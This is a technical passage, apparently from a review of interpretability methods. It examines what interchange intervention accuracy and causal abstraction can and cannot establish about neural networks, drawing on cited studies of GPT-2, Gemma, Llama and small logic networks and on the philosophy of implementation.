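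Their proposal is to assign different inputs to different algorithms. A network might add the first two numbers first when the first number is small, for example, and the last two first when it is larger. Inputs that no informative algorithm fits go to the trivial model. The strength of the combined hypothesis is then

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}},$$

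and its faithfulness is the IIA. A researcher fixes the IIA and looks for the assignment that explains the most inputs.

On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, Pîslar and colleagues found that no single algorithm explained more than half of the inputs with an IIA of 1.00. One combination of algorithms explained 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. When they lowered the required IIA to 0.80, every algorithm covered every input, so coverage could no longer be used to distinguish between the algorithms.

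Some of the improvement is guaranteed, because the procedure starts with the algorithm that covers the largest set of inputs and then adds sets from the others, so the combination can't do worse than its best member. The procedure also measures IIA only among inputs assigned to the same algorithm, which leaves out swaps between sets. The assignment is based on the results of the swaps, so it need not correspond to any rule about the inputs.

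### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

Li and colleagues add the missing rule in their 2026 method. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap is evidence against the explanation rather than a sign that the network can't do the task. After finding an alignment, they test every pair of inputs in a sample. A pair is interchange-consistent if, for every variable of the algorithm, the swap gives the predicted output in both directions.

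They then draw a graph in which each input is a point and a line joins each consistent pair. A set of inputs on which the explanation never fails is a clique, meaning that every two points in it are joined. Finding the largest clique in a big graph is generally intractable, and a few failures would stop an otherwise good set from being a clique. Li and colleagues therefore accept near-cliques, in which at least 98 per cent of the possible lines are present. A greedy search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps the largest near-clique it finds, the "target bucket". They can repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

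The last step is to train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to from the input's features. These can be human-assigned labels or features from a sparse autoencoder. If the classifier works on new inputs, the boundary between buckets isn't just an accident of the sample.

Their main example is a GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to compute

$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3,$$

where each of o1, o2 and o3 records whether two symbols in the prompt are equal or different and is true about half the time. The network reaches 99.7 per cent accuracy. Li and colleagues deliberately began with an algorithm whose only variable is the answer, o5. DAS found it almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, but also found a direction at an earlier position, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

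A direction that carries only o3 explains this number. Let o4 stand for "o1 and o2", which is true a quarter of the time. Swapping o5 should produce the source's answer, but if the swap transfers only o3, the network combines the source's o3 with the base's o4.

| Base's o4 | Source's o4 | Share of swaps | Predicted output | Output if only o3 moves | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 56.25% | source's o3 | source's o3 | all |
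| True | True | 6.25% | True | True | all |
| False | True | 18.75% | True | source's o3 | half |
| True | False | 18.75% | source's o3 | True | half |

The matches add up to 81 per cent, close to the 78 per cent that DAS obtained. A direction with no effect would score 53 per cent. The DAS score more likely comes from a clean representation of something other than the answer, though it could easily be mistaken for evidence of a noisy representation of the answer.

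After sorting, the target bucket contained mostly inputs for which o4 is false, where o5 and o3 have the same value. The remaining inputs were mostly ones for which o4 is true. Classifiers based on the truth values and on autoencoder features both predicted the buckets for new inputs. Li and colleagues then treated o4 as a separate variable and found a near-perfect alignment for it at a later position. They repeated the procedure on a weaker signal for o4 in layer 5, which separated the inputs by o1. They conclude that the network computes the formula as written rather than the equivalent (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3), but they report alignment searches only for o1 to o4, not for the equivalent formula's two intermediate variables.

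### Positions in a list and languages of cities

The second task uses Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. The prompt lists ten groups such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer by the group's position in the list. If so, copying the final token's activations from a source prompt that asks about the third group should make the model name the third person in the base prompt's list. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found that this works near the beginning and end of the list but poorly in the middle.

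Li and colleagues tested 512 correctly answered prompts at layer 15 and found that only 24 per cent of the pairs were consistent. The sorting, which did not use the known result, put most questions about the first three groups and the last group in the target bucket, and most other questions outside it. A classifier that used only the group's position selected new prompts with an IIA of 90 per cent, and 81 per cent of their pairs were consistent. For a classifier that used autoencoder features, these figures were 98 and 97 per cent. Position is therefore only part of the condition, although a classifier can improve its score by accepting fewer prompts, so the comparison depends on how many each one kept.

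For the third task, they used a benchmark of facts about cities and looked for the subspace in which Llama 3.1 8B stores a city's language. They trained the subspace with a version of DAS that also penalises changes to other facts, such as the continent. On held-out cities, the IIA was 14.3 per cent, and about 10 per cent of pairs were consistent. The sorting produced one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. The remaining cities, which speak other languages, had a very low score. A classifier reproduced this division with 90 per cent accuracy.

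Li and colleagues describe the subspace as highly faithful for English and Spanish, but the 98 per cent is almost no evidence of this. When both cities are English-speaking, the algorithm predicts that swapping the language changes nothing, so a subspace with no effect on the output would pass. Such a subspace would join two cities exactly when they share a language, so the sorting would first pick out the most common language and then the next most common. The classifier doesn't strengthen the evidence, since it may only show that the model's features can be used to identify English-speaking cities.

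The other buckets differ a good deal in this respect.

| Bucket | Swaps that should change nothing |
|---|---|
| Logic task, o4 false | 50% |
| Logic task, o4 true | 100% |
| Lists, first three groups and last | about 25%, if all four are equally common |
| Cities, English or Spanish | 100% |

A high score in the first and third buckets is informative because at least half of the predictions there involve a change. In the second, the answer is True for every input, so no swap should change it. Geiger and colleagues describe the extreme case in their general theory, where each input serves as its own source and IIA reduces to the network's ordinary accuracy. Counting only the swaps that should change the output would remove these uninformative successes from any bucket.

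### Choosing the inputs after seeing the results

Selecting inputs by their success is bound to raise the score, so a researcher needs to know how large a bucket luck alone would produce. Suppose that the lines in a graph of n inputs were placed at random, each present with probability p. The expected number of cliques of size k is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k(k-1)/2}.$$

For the list task, with n = 512 and p = 0.24, this gives an expected count of about 170 cliques of seven inputs, 0.5 of eight and 0.0003 of nine. A bucket that held the questions about four of the ten positions would have around 200 inputs, which is too many to be due to chance. The classifier's success on new prompts is also evidence against chance.

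Neither check protects against a false explanation that fits the model exactly under some condition. Applying the method to all four inputs of the equal-inputs puzzle shows this. If the model used the second input, as the false explanation claims, a swap would produce the source's x2, but it produces the source's x1. The overall IIA is 0.50. The only consistent pair is (0, 0) with (1, 1), so these two inputs form the target bucket, with an IIA of 1.00. A classifier would learn the rule "x1 = x2" and sort every input correctly. Swaps within the bucket also change the output, so the bucket isn't trivial like that of the English-speaking cities.

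The size of its bucket exposes the false explanation, which fits only two of the four inputs, while the algorithm that credits the first input fits all four. Researchers therefore need to report bucket size next to the score, as Pîslar and colleagues do with strength, and test rival algorithms on the same full set of inputs. Failures outside the bucket are also evidence, and reporting only the target bucket would omit the most useful part of the result. In the logic task, the failed swaps between buckets showed that the direction didn't carry the whole answer, while the high scores within buckets were compatible with the wrong hypothesis.

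Li and colleagues use the partition mainly to find out what an explanation lacks. Choosing inputs afterwards does little harm for that purpose, because the revised algorithm has to pass a new test. It becomes a problem if researchers treat the bucket as the final claim. Li and colleagues also expect large buckets to be harder to find when an algorithm has several variables. If each swap succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a pair is consistent with probability 0.81 for one variable but 0.53 for three. An account of a more complicated task could therefore be fairly accurate everywhere and still have no large set of inputs on which it is nearly exact.

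## What interchange intervention accuracy leaves unchecked

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tests only part of what causal abstraction requires, even when every swap succeeds on a well-chosen set of inputs. The matching condition compares all the algorithm's variables after every allowed intervention, whereas IIA compares only the final outputs after a sample of swaps on the parts of the network that the researcher has aligned.

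### Right outputs from wrong intermediate steps

Suppose a network takes a number x, copies it into two neurons p and q, and outputs p + q − x. A researcher proposes a causal chain in which P copies the input, Q copies P, and the output copies Q. They align P with p and Q with q, and use 2 as the base input and 5 as the source input.

| Swapped | p | q | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
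| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| P | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P and Q | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Swapping either variable alone gives the source's answer for any pair of numbers, so the IIA for single swaps is 1.00. But q doesn't copy p. Swapping p leaves q at 2, where the algorithm predicts 5. The researcher could discover this by reading q after swapping p, or by swapping both at once.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder case. The low-level system computes m = 2x and outputs m + 3, while the explanation computes M = 3x and outputs ⅔M + 3. With base input 1 and source input 4, a swap raises m from 2 to 8 and M from 3 to 12, and both outputs are 11. If M is meant to equal m, the explanation is wrong, because setting both to 6 gives 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation. But if M stands for 1.5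 times m, the explanation is correct. IIA can't distinguish these claims because it never uses the variable's values, only activations copied from a source run.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is convenient for language models because it compares only outputs. To compare intermediate values, a researcher would have to decide beforehand which activations stand for which value. In a trained network this takes some kind of decoder, and a powerful decoder may compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the activations, as powerful probes did.

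Comparing outputs is least informative when the aligned variable lies close to the output. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which uses further training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, tested the known algorithm for indirect object identification on GPT-2. Swapping the name movers, the heads that copy the answer, gave an IIA of 0.995 for both the condensed circuit and the unmodified model, and 0.985 for a circuit from the frozen model. Swapping the earlier heads that signal name order was more informative. The frozen circuit, cut to the size of the condensed one, fell to chance on the task in two of three runs. In the third, it scored 0.845 on the swaps, compared with 0.965 for the condensed circuit.

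### What the rest of the network does

An explanation that names a few components usually implies that the others don't matter for the task, but ordinary IIA doesn't test this. For example, suppose an algorithm computes 3x + 2 using one variable, V = 3x. A network could compute the same function with a neuron a = 3x, aligned with V, and two other neurons, b = x and c = −x, by outputting a + b + c + 2. Every swap of a gives the output the algorithm predicts, but swapping b alone also changes the output, and no variable in the algorithm accounts for that change.

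Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) use the same function in *InterpBench* to explain a weakness of interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's weights until swaps agree with a chosen algorithm. They wanted small transformers with a known algorithm so that others could test interpretability methods on them. After standard interchange intervention training, some components outside the intended circuit affected the output much more than they should have.

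Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the components outside the circuit during training and penalised any change in the output. Strict IIA is the share of these swaps that leave the output unchanged. Their 16 main models scored 100 per cent on both ordinary and strict IIA.

With a learned alignment map, the equivalent test is to keep the variables' coordinates from the base and take the leftover coordinates from the source:

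$$h^{*} = \phi^{-1}\Big(P_0\,\phi\big(h(s)\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j\,\phi\big(h(b)\big)\Big).$$

Changing the rest of the layer should leave the output the same if the aligned variables contain everything the later steps need. In the hierarchical equality task, Y1 and Y2 meet this condition if they are in the same layer. The Left Boundary algorithm for Alpaca doesn't meet it because it tracks only the lower bound, so the rest of the layer still has to carry the price and the upper bound. A strict test therefore requires the explanation to specify which information may remain outside the aligned variables.

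### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten simulated systems, including a gas of 128 particles, a predator-prey population, a gene network, several circuits, the MOS 6502 processor and a small transformer. For each, they supplied an accepted high-level explanation, a hand-built translation, and deliberately broken versions. They tested more than thirty metrics. A good metric should assign an error of at most 0.10 to a valid explanation and at least 0.15 to an invalid one.

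They also propose a metric of their own, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). The top-down version works as follows.

1. Choose at random how many of the algorithm's variables to set, which ones, and to what values.
2. Run the translation τ backwards to find a low-level state with those values.
3. In some samples, also overwrite the variables that the explanation leaves out with random noise, and change nothing in the algorithm.
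4. Run both models, translate the low-level result and measure its distance from the algorithm's.
5. Average the distances.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu,\,\mu,\,u}\Big[D\big(\mathcal{A}(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(\nu)),\ \tau_Y(\mathcal{N}(Y \mid u,\ \mathrm{do}(\mu)))\big)\Big],$$

where ν is the intervention on the algorithm, μ a matching low-level one, u the influences from outside the model, and D the distance. Y can be any set of the algorithm's variables, so the score can include intermediate ones. A bottom-up version draws the low-level intervention first and translates it upwards.

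In the benchmark, the causal metrics separated valid from invalid explanations most reliably, while measures of prediction error, sensitivity to inputs or shared information didn't do so consistently. The clearest comparison comes from six small experiments, each with one deliberate mistake. The table shows whether each metric scored the valid and invalid versions significantly differently over 100 runs.

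| Mistake in the explanation | IIA | CAE without step 3 | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a variable that scales the output | no | no | yes |
| It omits a backup path | no | no | yes |
| Wrong intermediate values, right output | no | yes | yes |
| It treats a variable with no effect as a cause | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong rule for a value that never occurs | yes | yes | yes |
| It treats a real cause as having no effect | no | yes | yes |

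IIA's failures in the first three rows follow from its definition, but the last two rows seem inconsistent with it. In the final experiment, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation computes y = 3x + 2 directly from the input. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, swapping m changes the system's output from 5 to 14, but the explanation predicts 5, so IIA should detect the error. In the fifth experiment, no source input produces the value on which the two rules differ, so IIA should not detect the error. The benchmark's implementation of IIA may therefore differ from the usual one, and these two rows are poor evidence about IIA as researchers normally use it.

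The output is "m or (a xor b)", and the backup path through a and b becomes active only if something disturbs them separately, which doesn't happen in ordinary runs. Under CAE, the explanation is still invalid. Whether that is right depends on the claim being made, as it did with the dormant pathways that unnatural internal states can activate.

Much of this is hard to apply to language models. Step 2 requires translating a value in the explanation back into a low-level state. This is easy for a circuit, where any voltage between 4.5 and 5.5 means 1. In a language model, researchers have to record activations that correspond to the value on real inputs, and copying those into another run is an interchange intervention again. Step 3 would be even harder to apply, because the explanation typically leaves out most of the network, and random noise there would spoil the output however good the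 explanation was. Swapping in values from other inputs, as strict IIA does, seems more workable.

The benchmark's only neural network is a transformer compiled from a program that ranks three numbers, and the translation covers only its inputs and outputs. In at least eight of the ten systems, the explanation leaves nothing out, so step 3 has nothing to act on. The translations are also correct by construction, whereas in work on language models the translation is usually the most doubtful part. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE doesn't by itself stop someone from designing a complicated map that passes. Failing on three-line calculations is a good reason to distrust a metric, but the benchmark gives much less reason to trust CAE on a language model.

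### Causes that stand in for each other

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that two old problems from the philosophy of causation affect most experiments on neural networks. Researchers who intervene on a network usually count something as a cause if the effect would have been different without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. By this criterion, neither rock caused the damage, because the other would still have broken the bottle.

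In a network, the two rocks could be two copies of the same variable. The table shows what happens to a true explanation if the researcher knows about only one copy and a later unit combines the two with "or" or "and".

| Base | Source | Predicted output | "Or", one copy swapped | "And", one copy swapped | Both copies swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
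| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the four combinations are equally common, swapping one copy gives an IIA of 0.75 in both networks. A researcher might attribute this to a noisy representation or a slightly wrong algorithm, even though each network stores the variable perfectly in two places. Reporting IIA separately for each direction of change in the output would help, because the "or" network fails only when the swap should turn the output off, and the "and" network only when it should turn the output on.

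*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a search method that compares two kinds of intervention. "Noising" puts activations from an altered input into a normal run, and "denoising" puts normal activations into an altered run. Noising finds all the components that an "and" needs but may miss some that feed an "or", while denoising does the reverse. Connections found only by noising therefore belong to an "and", those found only by denoising belong to an "or", and those found by both have additive effects. The two searches need comparable thresholds, or some additive connections will end up in the wrong group.

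A redundant cause can also act only when another fails. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle had she missed. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller counts the "backup heads" that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit as an example. Removing known components and testing again can reveal such backups. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because there is no obvious place to start.

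The direct remedy is to intervene on several components together. The definition of an interchange intervention already allows this, and software such as *pyvene* (2024) can patch activations from several sources into one run. But there are too many combinations to try them all. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, along with more varied data and interventions that switch a component on as well as off. A greedy search that removes components one at a time can still miss a copy, because it may discard the first of two copies as useless and keep only the second. DAS can learn a subspace that covers both copies only if they are in the same layer.

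It is unclear how often this matters in language models. Mueller says nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model. Components with similar roles more often add to each other's effects, so each has a measurable influence. The attention heads that share the name-order signal in GPT-2 seem to do this, although IIA is too coarse to detect their separate effects.

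### Chains of causes that don't carry through

The other problem concerns sequences of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. But the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger. If B stands for the boulder and D for ducking, the rules are

$$D = B, \qquad \text{survives} = (\text{not } B)\ \text{or}\ D.$$

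Both steps are real dependencies, yet changing B and letting the effects propagate never changes the outcome. Testing each arrow of an algorithm separately therefore doesn't show what the whole chain does.

When only B is swapped in this case, IIA can't distinguish the right part of the network from a part that has no effect at all. The algorithm correctly predicts that swapping B leaves the output unchanged, so aligning B with either part scores 1.00. One way to tell the two alignments apart is to change B from 0 to 1 while holding D at 0, which should make the hiker die if the alignment is right. Another is to read D after swapping B.

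Mueller cites conditions from Halpern that are sufficient for dependence to be transitive, meaning that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. The conditions are that A can produce every value of B and that every path from A to C passes through B. The second condition rarely holds when B is a single neuron or attention head, because information can reach C by many other routes. It does hold when B is the whole residual stream after a layer, but that is too coarse to explain much.

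A common response is to keep only components that affect the output, which would leave the boulder out of the explanation. Mueller shows what this misses with a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. An earlier analysis had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. When he measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found features for individual numbers in the first layer, for number sequences in the next, and for increasing sequences in the one after. He also found a feature for citations, which may only reflect the texts in the sample. Including every local cause would make the explanation unreadable, so he recommends keeping some of them and using varied data to filter out the incidental ones.

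### How precise the score is

IIA is normally an average over a sample of swaps, and a small sample can easily miss a rare failure. If an explanation fails on 1 per cent of swaps, a random sample of 30 has only a 26 per cent chance of including a failure, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 300 swaps. Méloux and colleagues found that about 30 interventions were enough to detect most of their broken explanations, but those explanations mostly failed often.

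Searching across many sites makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher tests 100 sites with 200 fresh swaps each, and the true interchange intervention accuracy is 0.80 at every site. The highest measured accuracy will typically be about 0.87.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a statistical procedure for these evaluations. The researcher first declares which distribution of inputs and which distribution of interventions the claim is about. The true score θ is then the average over both, and the experiment estimates it. With n independent swaps, fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability 1 − δ that

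$$|\hat\theta_n - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 swaps and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.043. This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value however often the researcher checks. The simplest version has a wider margin of 0.095 at 1,000 swaps.

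A better version treats each candidate value m as a betting game. A gambler starts with capital of 1 and bets on whether the next result B_t will be above or below m:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big).$$

The stake λ_t may depend only on earlier results. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore excludes any m for which the capital reaches 20. The interval shrinks quickly when results vary little, which happens when nearly every swap succeeds.

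The procedure also lets a researcher look for failures during the test. The sampler draws some swaps from the declared distribution and others from where failures seem likely. If it picks a swap ten times as often as the declared distribution would, that swap counts a tenth as much, so the estimate still applies to the original claim. In Asiaee's tests, this was more useful for finding failures than for confirming high scores. In one case, it raised the number of swaps needed from 64 to 131.

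That case involved a handwritten-digit recognition network with one layer reduced from 512 to 256 units. When each retained unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the reduced network scored 0.99. The betting method certified a score of at least 0.90 after 64 swaps, while the simpler method needed 1,141. When the chance was raised to 50 per cent, the same network scored 0.69. A certificate therefore means little unless the distribution of interventions is also stated, just as a score depends on the inputs used.

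For a search over K candidates, the simplest correction is to allow each candidate an error probability of δ/K. This works for a list of layers or heads but not for DAS, which searches a continuous range of maps. With DAS, the researcher has to fix the map first and then evaluate it on fresh inputs. Reusing inputs across pairs also weakens the guarantee, because the 262,144 ordered pairs formed from 512 prompts are far from independent evidence about new prompts.

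Asiaee also tested five circuits for IOI in GPT-2 Small, with 3 to 13 attention heads. The score was the share of the model's normal preference for the correct name that patching restored. All five had estimates between 0.959 and 0.972, and the betting method certified a score of at least 0.95 for each within 2,000 prompts. Asiaee says explicitly that the method deals with estimation and not with whether an abstraction captures the right causal structure, so these results don't establish which circuit best describes the model.

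Sutter and colleagues fitted nine false carry variables to Llama, and all nine scored at least 96.6 per cent on interchange intervention accuracy. If each score came from 1,000 independent test swaps, Hoeffding's inequality would certify accuracies above 91 per cent for all nine false variables, even after correcting for the number of variables.

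## Rival algorithms and the meaning of implementation

Testing more swaps makes a score more precise, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that both score 1.00. It's hard to know how often such ties occur in a language model, because nobody can list every algorithm the model might be running. In a network with only a handful of neurons, researchers can come close to trying every possible algorithm.

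### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three co-authors asked whether explanations of small networks that compute logic functions are identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the criteria single out one explanation. Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true.

They searched in two directions. In the algorithm-first search, which works like causal abstraction, they took a formula for XOR, tried to match its intermediate steps with every group of neurons, and kept the alignments with an IIA of 1.00. There are 56 such formulas that use "and", "or" and "not" up to a depth of three. In the circuit-first search, which is common in other interpretability work, they ran every possible sub-network by itself, kept the ones that made no errors, and then looked for logic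 gates that the neurons in those sub-networks could be computing.

The paper gives both results for two XOR networks, each with two hidden layers of three neurons.

| Search | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 159 perfect alignments for the two formulas tested | 4 of the 56 formulas fit |
| Circuit first | 85 circuits with 45,543 interpretations | 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations |

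The researchers then varied the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search and from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

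By contrast, training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, though going beyond four gates made no significant difference. Some of the ambiguity therefore seems to come from spare capacity. A language model has far more neurons than these networks, but it also has to learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether explanations of it would be more or less ambiguous.

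The only larger test used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which are as small as the XOR networks, contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. Each can be combined with all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least as many. This count does not measure how many algorithms would pass a swap test.

### Which explanations conflict

The paper calls two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same search strategy but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This standard is loose because two explanations that meet it can both be true. For example, the Left Boundary algorithm for Alpaca is a less detailed version of the algorithm with both boundaries, but the standard counts them as incompatible because they are different algorithms.

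A stricter standard is whether the explanations predict different results. Write ŷ₁(x, i) and ŷ₂(x, i) for the outputs they predict on input x after an intervention i on the network. They are compatible if

$$\hat y_1(x,i) = \hat y_2(x,i)$$

for every x and i about which both make a prediction. Two explanations with an IIA of 1.00 automatically agree on every swap that both have passed, since both match the network there. If they conflict, they must do so on an intervention that at least one of them hasn't faced.

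For example, the paper lists 24 interpretations of one circuit in the second network. I'll call the circuit's two neurons in the first hidden layer p and q, and its two in the second r and s. In one interpretation, p means "A and B are not both true", q means "neither is true", r means "if p then q", s means "p or q", and the output is "not r". Another interpretation differs only in the output, which is "s and not r".

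| Input (A, B) | p | q | r | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two interpretations disagree only when r and s are both 0, which never happens on an ordinary input. Copying s from a run on (1, 1) into a run on the base input (0, 1) creates this case. The output should then stay at 1 if the network computes "not r" and drop to 0 if it computes "s and not r", so this single swap would rule out at least one interpretation.

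Other interpretations in the list reverse the roles of p and q, so that p means "neither" and q means "not both". They can do this because each neuron's activations fall into three bands, for inputs with zero, one or two 1s, and the gate a neuron appears to compute depends on where one draws the line between 0 and 1. Both readings of p are correct but incomplete, and a three-valued description would include both. But the interpretations built on them conflict. If the base input is (0, 0) and p's value is taken from (0, 1), the original interpretation predicts an output of 0 and the reversed one predicts 1.

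The circuit-first search uses no swaps, so the huge number of interpretations it finds is weak evidence against causal abstraction. A few well-chosen interventions would probably eliminate most of them. The four formulas and the 159 alignments are more troubling because they passed the swap test. But that test changes one variable at a time and compares only final outputs, so some of these explanations may still conflict when two variables change together. The paper doesn't report such tests, but it recommends stricter requirements from causal abstraction, including a causal justification for every component an explanation leaves out.

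It also considers dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, any explanation that makes this possible might be good enough. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. By the standard above, though, those two are compatible. The comparison supports accepting several compatible explanations of a network, but it doesn't help justify a claim that the network uses one algorithm rather than another that predicts different results.

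Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't settle the matter either. The researchers point out that it would be odd to dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron.

### What interventions settle among 64 candidates

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for finding decisive interventions. The procedure starts with a list of candidate explanations that all fit the ordinary data. At each step, it picks the lowest-cost intervention on which some of the remaining candidates disagree, runs it on the network, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining candidates agree on every intervention up to a chosen cost.

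If the true explanation is on the list, the procedure never discards it. The explanations left at the end all make the same predictions, so each one correctly predicts the network's response to every intervention within the limit, including those that nobody ran.

They tested this on images of three handwritten digits, called the pointer, the left digit and the right digit. A digit is large if it is 5 or more. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one. The correct answer is 1 if the selected digit is large. In the recorded images, large digits were always red and small ones always green, so a network could solve the task by reading shape or colour. The table shows the four ways a network could classify a digit, with 1 for "large".

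| What the network reads | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large only if both agree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large if either says so | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle two columns never occur in the recorded images, no matter how many images are recorded. Four possibilities for each of three digits give 64 candidates.

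An intervention can recolour a digit or replace it with one of the other size. Allowing one or two of these changes at a time gives 21 possible interventions per image. Suppose the pointer and the right digit are large and red, and the left digit is small and green. Recolouring the right digit rules out two of the four ways of reading it, and replacing it with a small red digit distinguishes between the other two. The same two changes to the pointer reveal how the network reads it, because the output drops to 0 whenever the pointer starts selecting the left digit. Each test of the left digit needs two changes at once, one to make the pointer select it and one to alter it. Six interventions are therefore enough to find the correct candidate.

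Interventions don't always leave just one candidate explanation. If the network treats the pointer as large when either its shape or its colour indicates that it is, no single change can redirect it. Testing the left digit would then take three changes, which is over the limit. Four candidates survive, but they predict the same output for all 21 interventions within the limit.

Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 50 networks on 50 images each. When the interventions were limited to image changes, the procedure never needed more than six, the fewest that any method can guarantee for 64 candidates and yes-or-no answers. Every certificate was correct in the 53,496 runs in which the true explanation was on the list, including runs that chose interventions in other ways. Ordinary accuracy would have been badly misleading. The networks that had learned to use colour scored 100.0 per cent on ordinary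 images, but the intended explanation, which uses shape, mispredicted the results of 52 per cent of the interventions on them.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the true explanation isn't among the candidates. In ten of the networks, one unit encoded the pointer's size, but the output depended on the pointer through a separate path that bypassed that unit. When the researchers allowed swaps of internal units, none of the 64 candidates was right. The procedure still ended in agreement every time, because all the candidates had the output depending on that unit, so the procedure never tested whether it did.

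Running 20 random interventions afterwards exposed 93 per cent of these void certificates, but only 69 per cent in a similar experiment with continuous colours.

These networks had one unit for each digit, so the researchers knew where each variable was. In a language model, they would first have to learn an alignment map, as Khanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. The list would then have to include maps as well as algorithms. If it included every invertible map, a failed swap would never rule out an algorithm, because some other map would make the same algorithm fit the result.

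### Rocks, walls and alignment maps

Philosophers discussed this problem long before researchers began patching neural networks. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states.

Suppose an automaton goes through the states 1, 2, 1, 2. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so over four successive moments it is in four different states, a, b, c and d. If "state 1" means "a or c" and "state 2" means "b or d", the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. John Searle similarly thought that the wall behind him must contain some pattern of molecular movement with the same structure as the word processor WordStar. If such a mapping is enough to implement a program, saying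 that a brain or a neural network runs a particular program is uninformative.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did, whereas a program also specifies what would have happened from other states. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move to the right next state from any state it could have been in. Interchange interventions build this requirement into causal abstraction.

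Chalmers also saw that counterfactuals alone don't solve the problem. Suppose the object contains a clock, which keeps moving through new states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The dial can record the automaton's starting state, and the clock can record the number of steps since then. Together they determine which state the automaton should be in, so one can label every combination of the two with the correct state, including combinations that never occur. For an automaton with inputs, a record of the inputs serves much the same purpose, as long as the object gives the right outputs.

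His solution was to consider programs whose states consist of several variables and to require a separate part of the physical system for each variable. This is close to constructive abstraction, where each variable has its own neurons. A rock can't easily meet this requirement, because its parts would have to affect one another in the same way as the program's variables.

An unrestricted alignment map removes that protection. Its coordinates don't have to correspond to separate parts of the network. In the proof by Sutter and colleagues, each coordinate identifies the entire input, so the coordinates work like Chalmers's record of the inputs. The theorem assumes that no layer loses information, which guarantees the record, and that the network solves the task, which guarantees the right outputs. A rotation also mixes neurons, but it is much more limited in how it can relabel their states.

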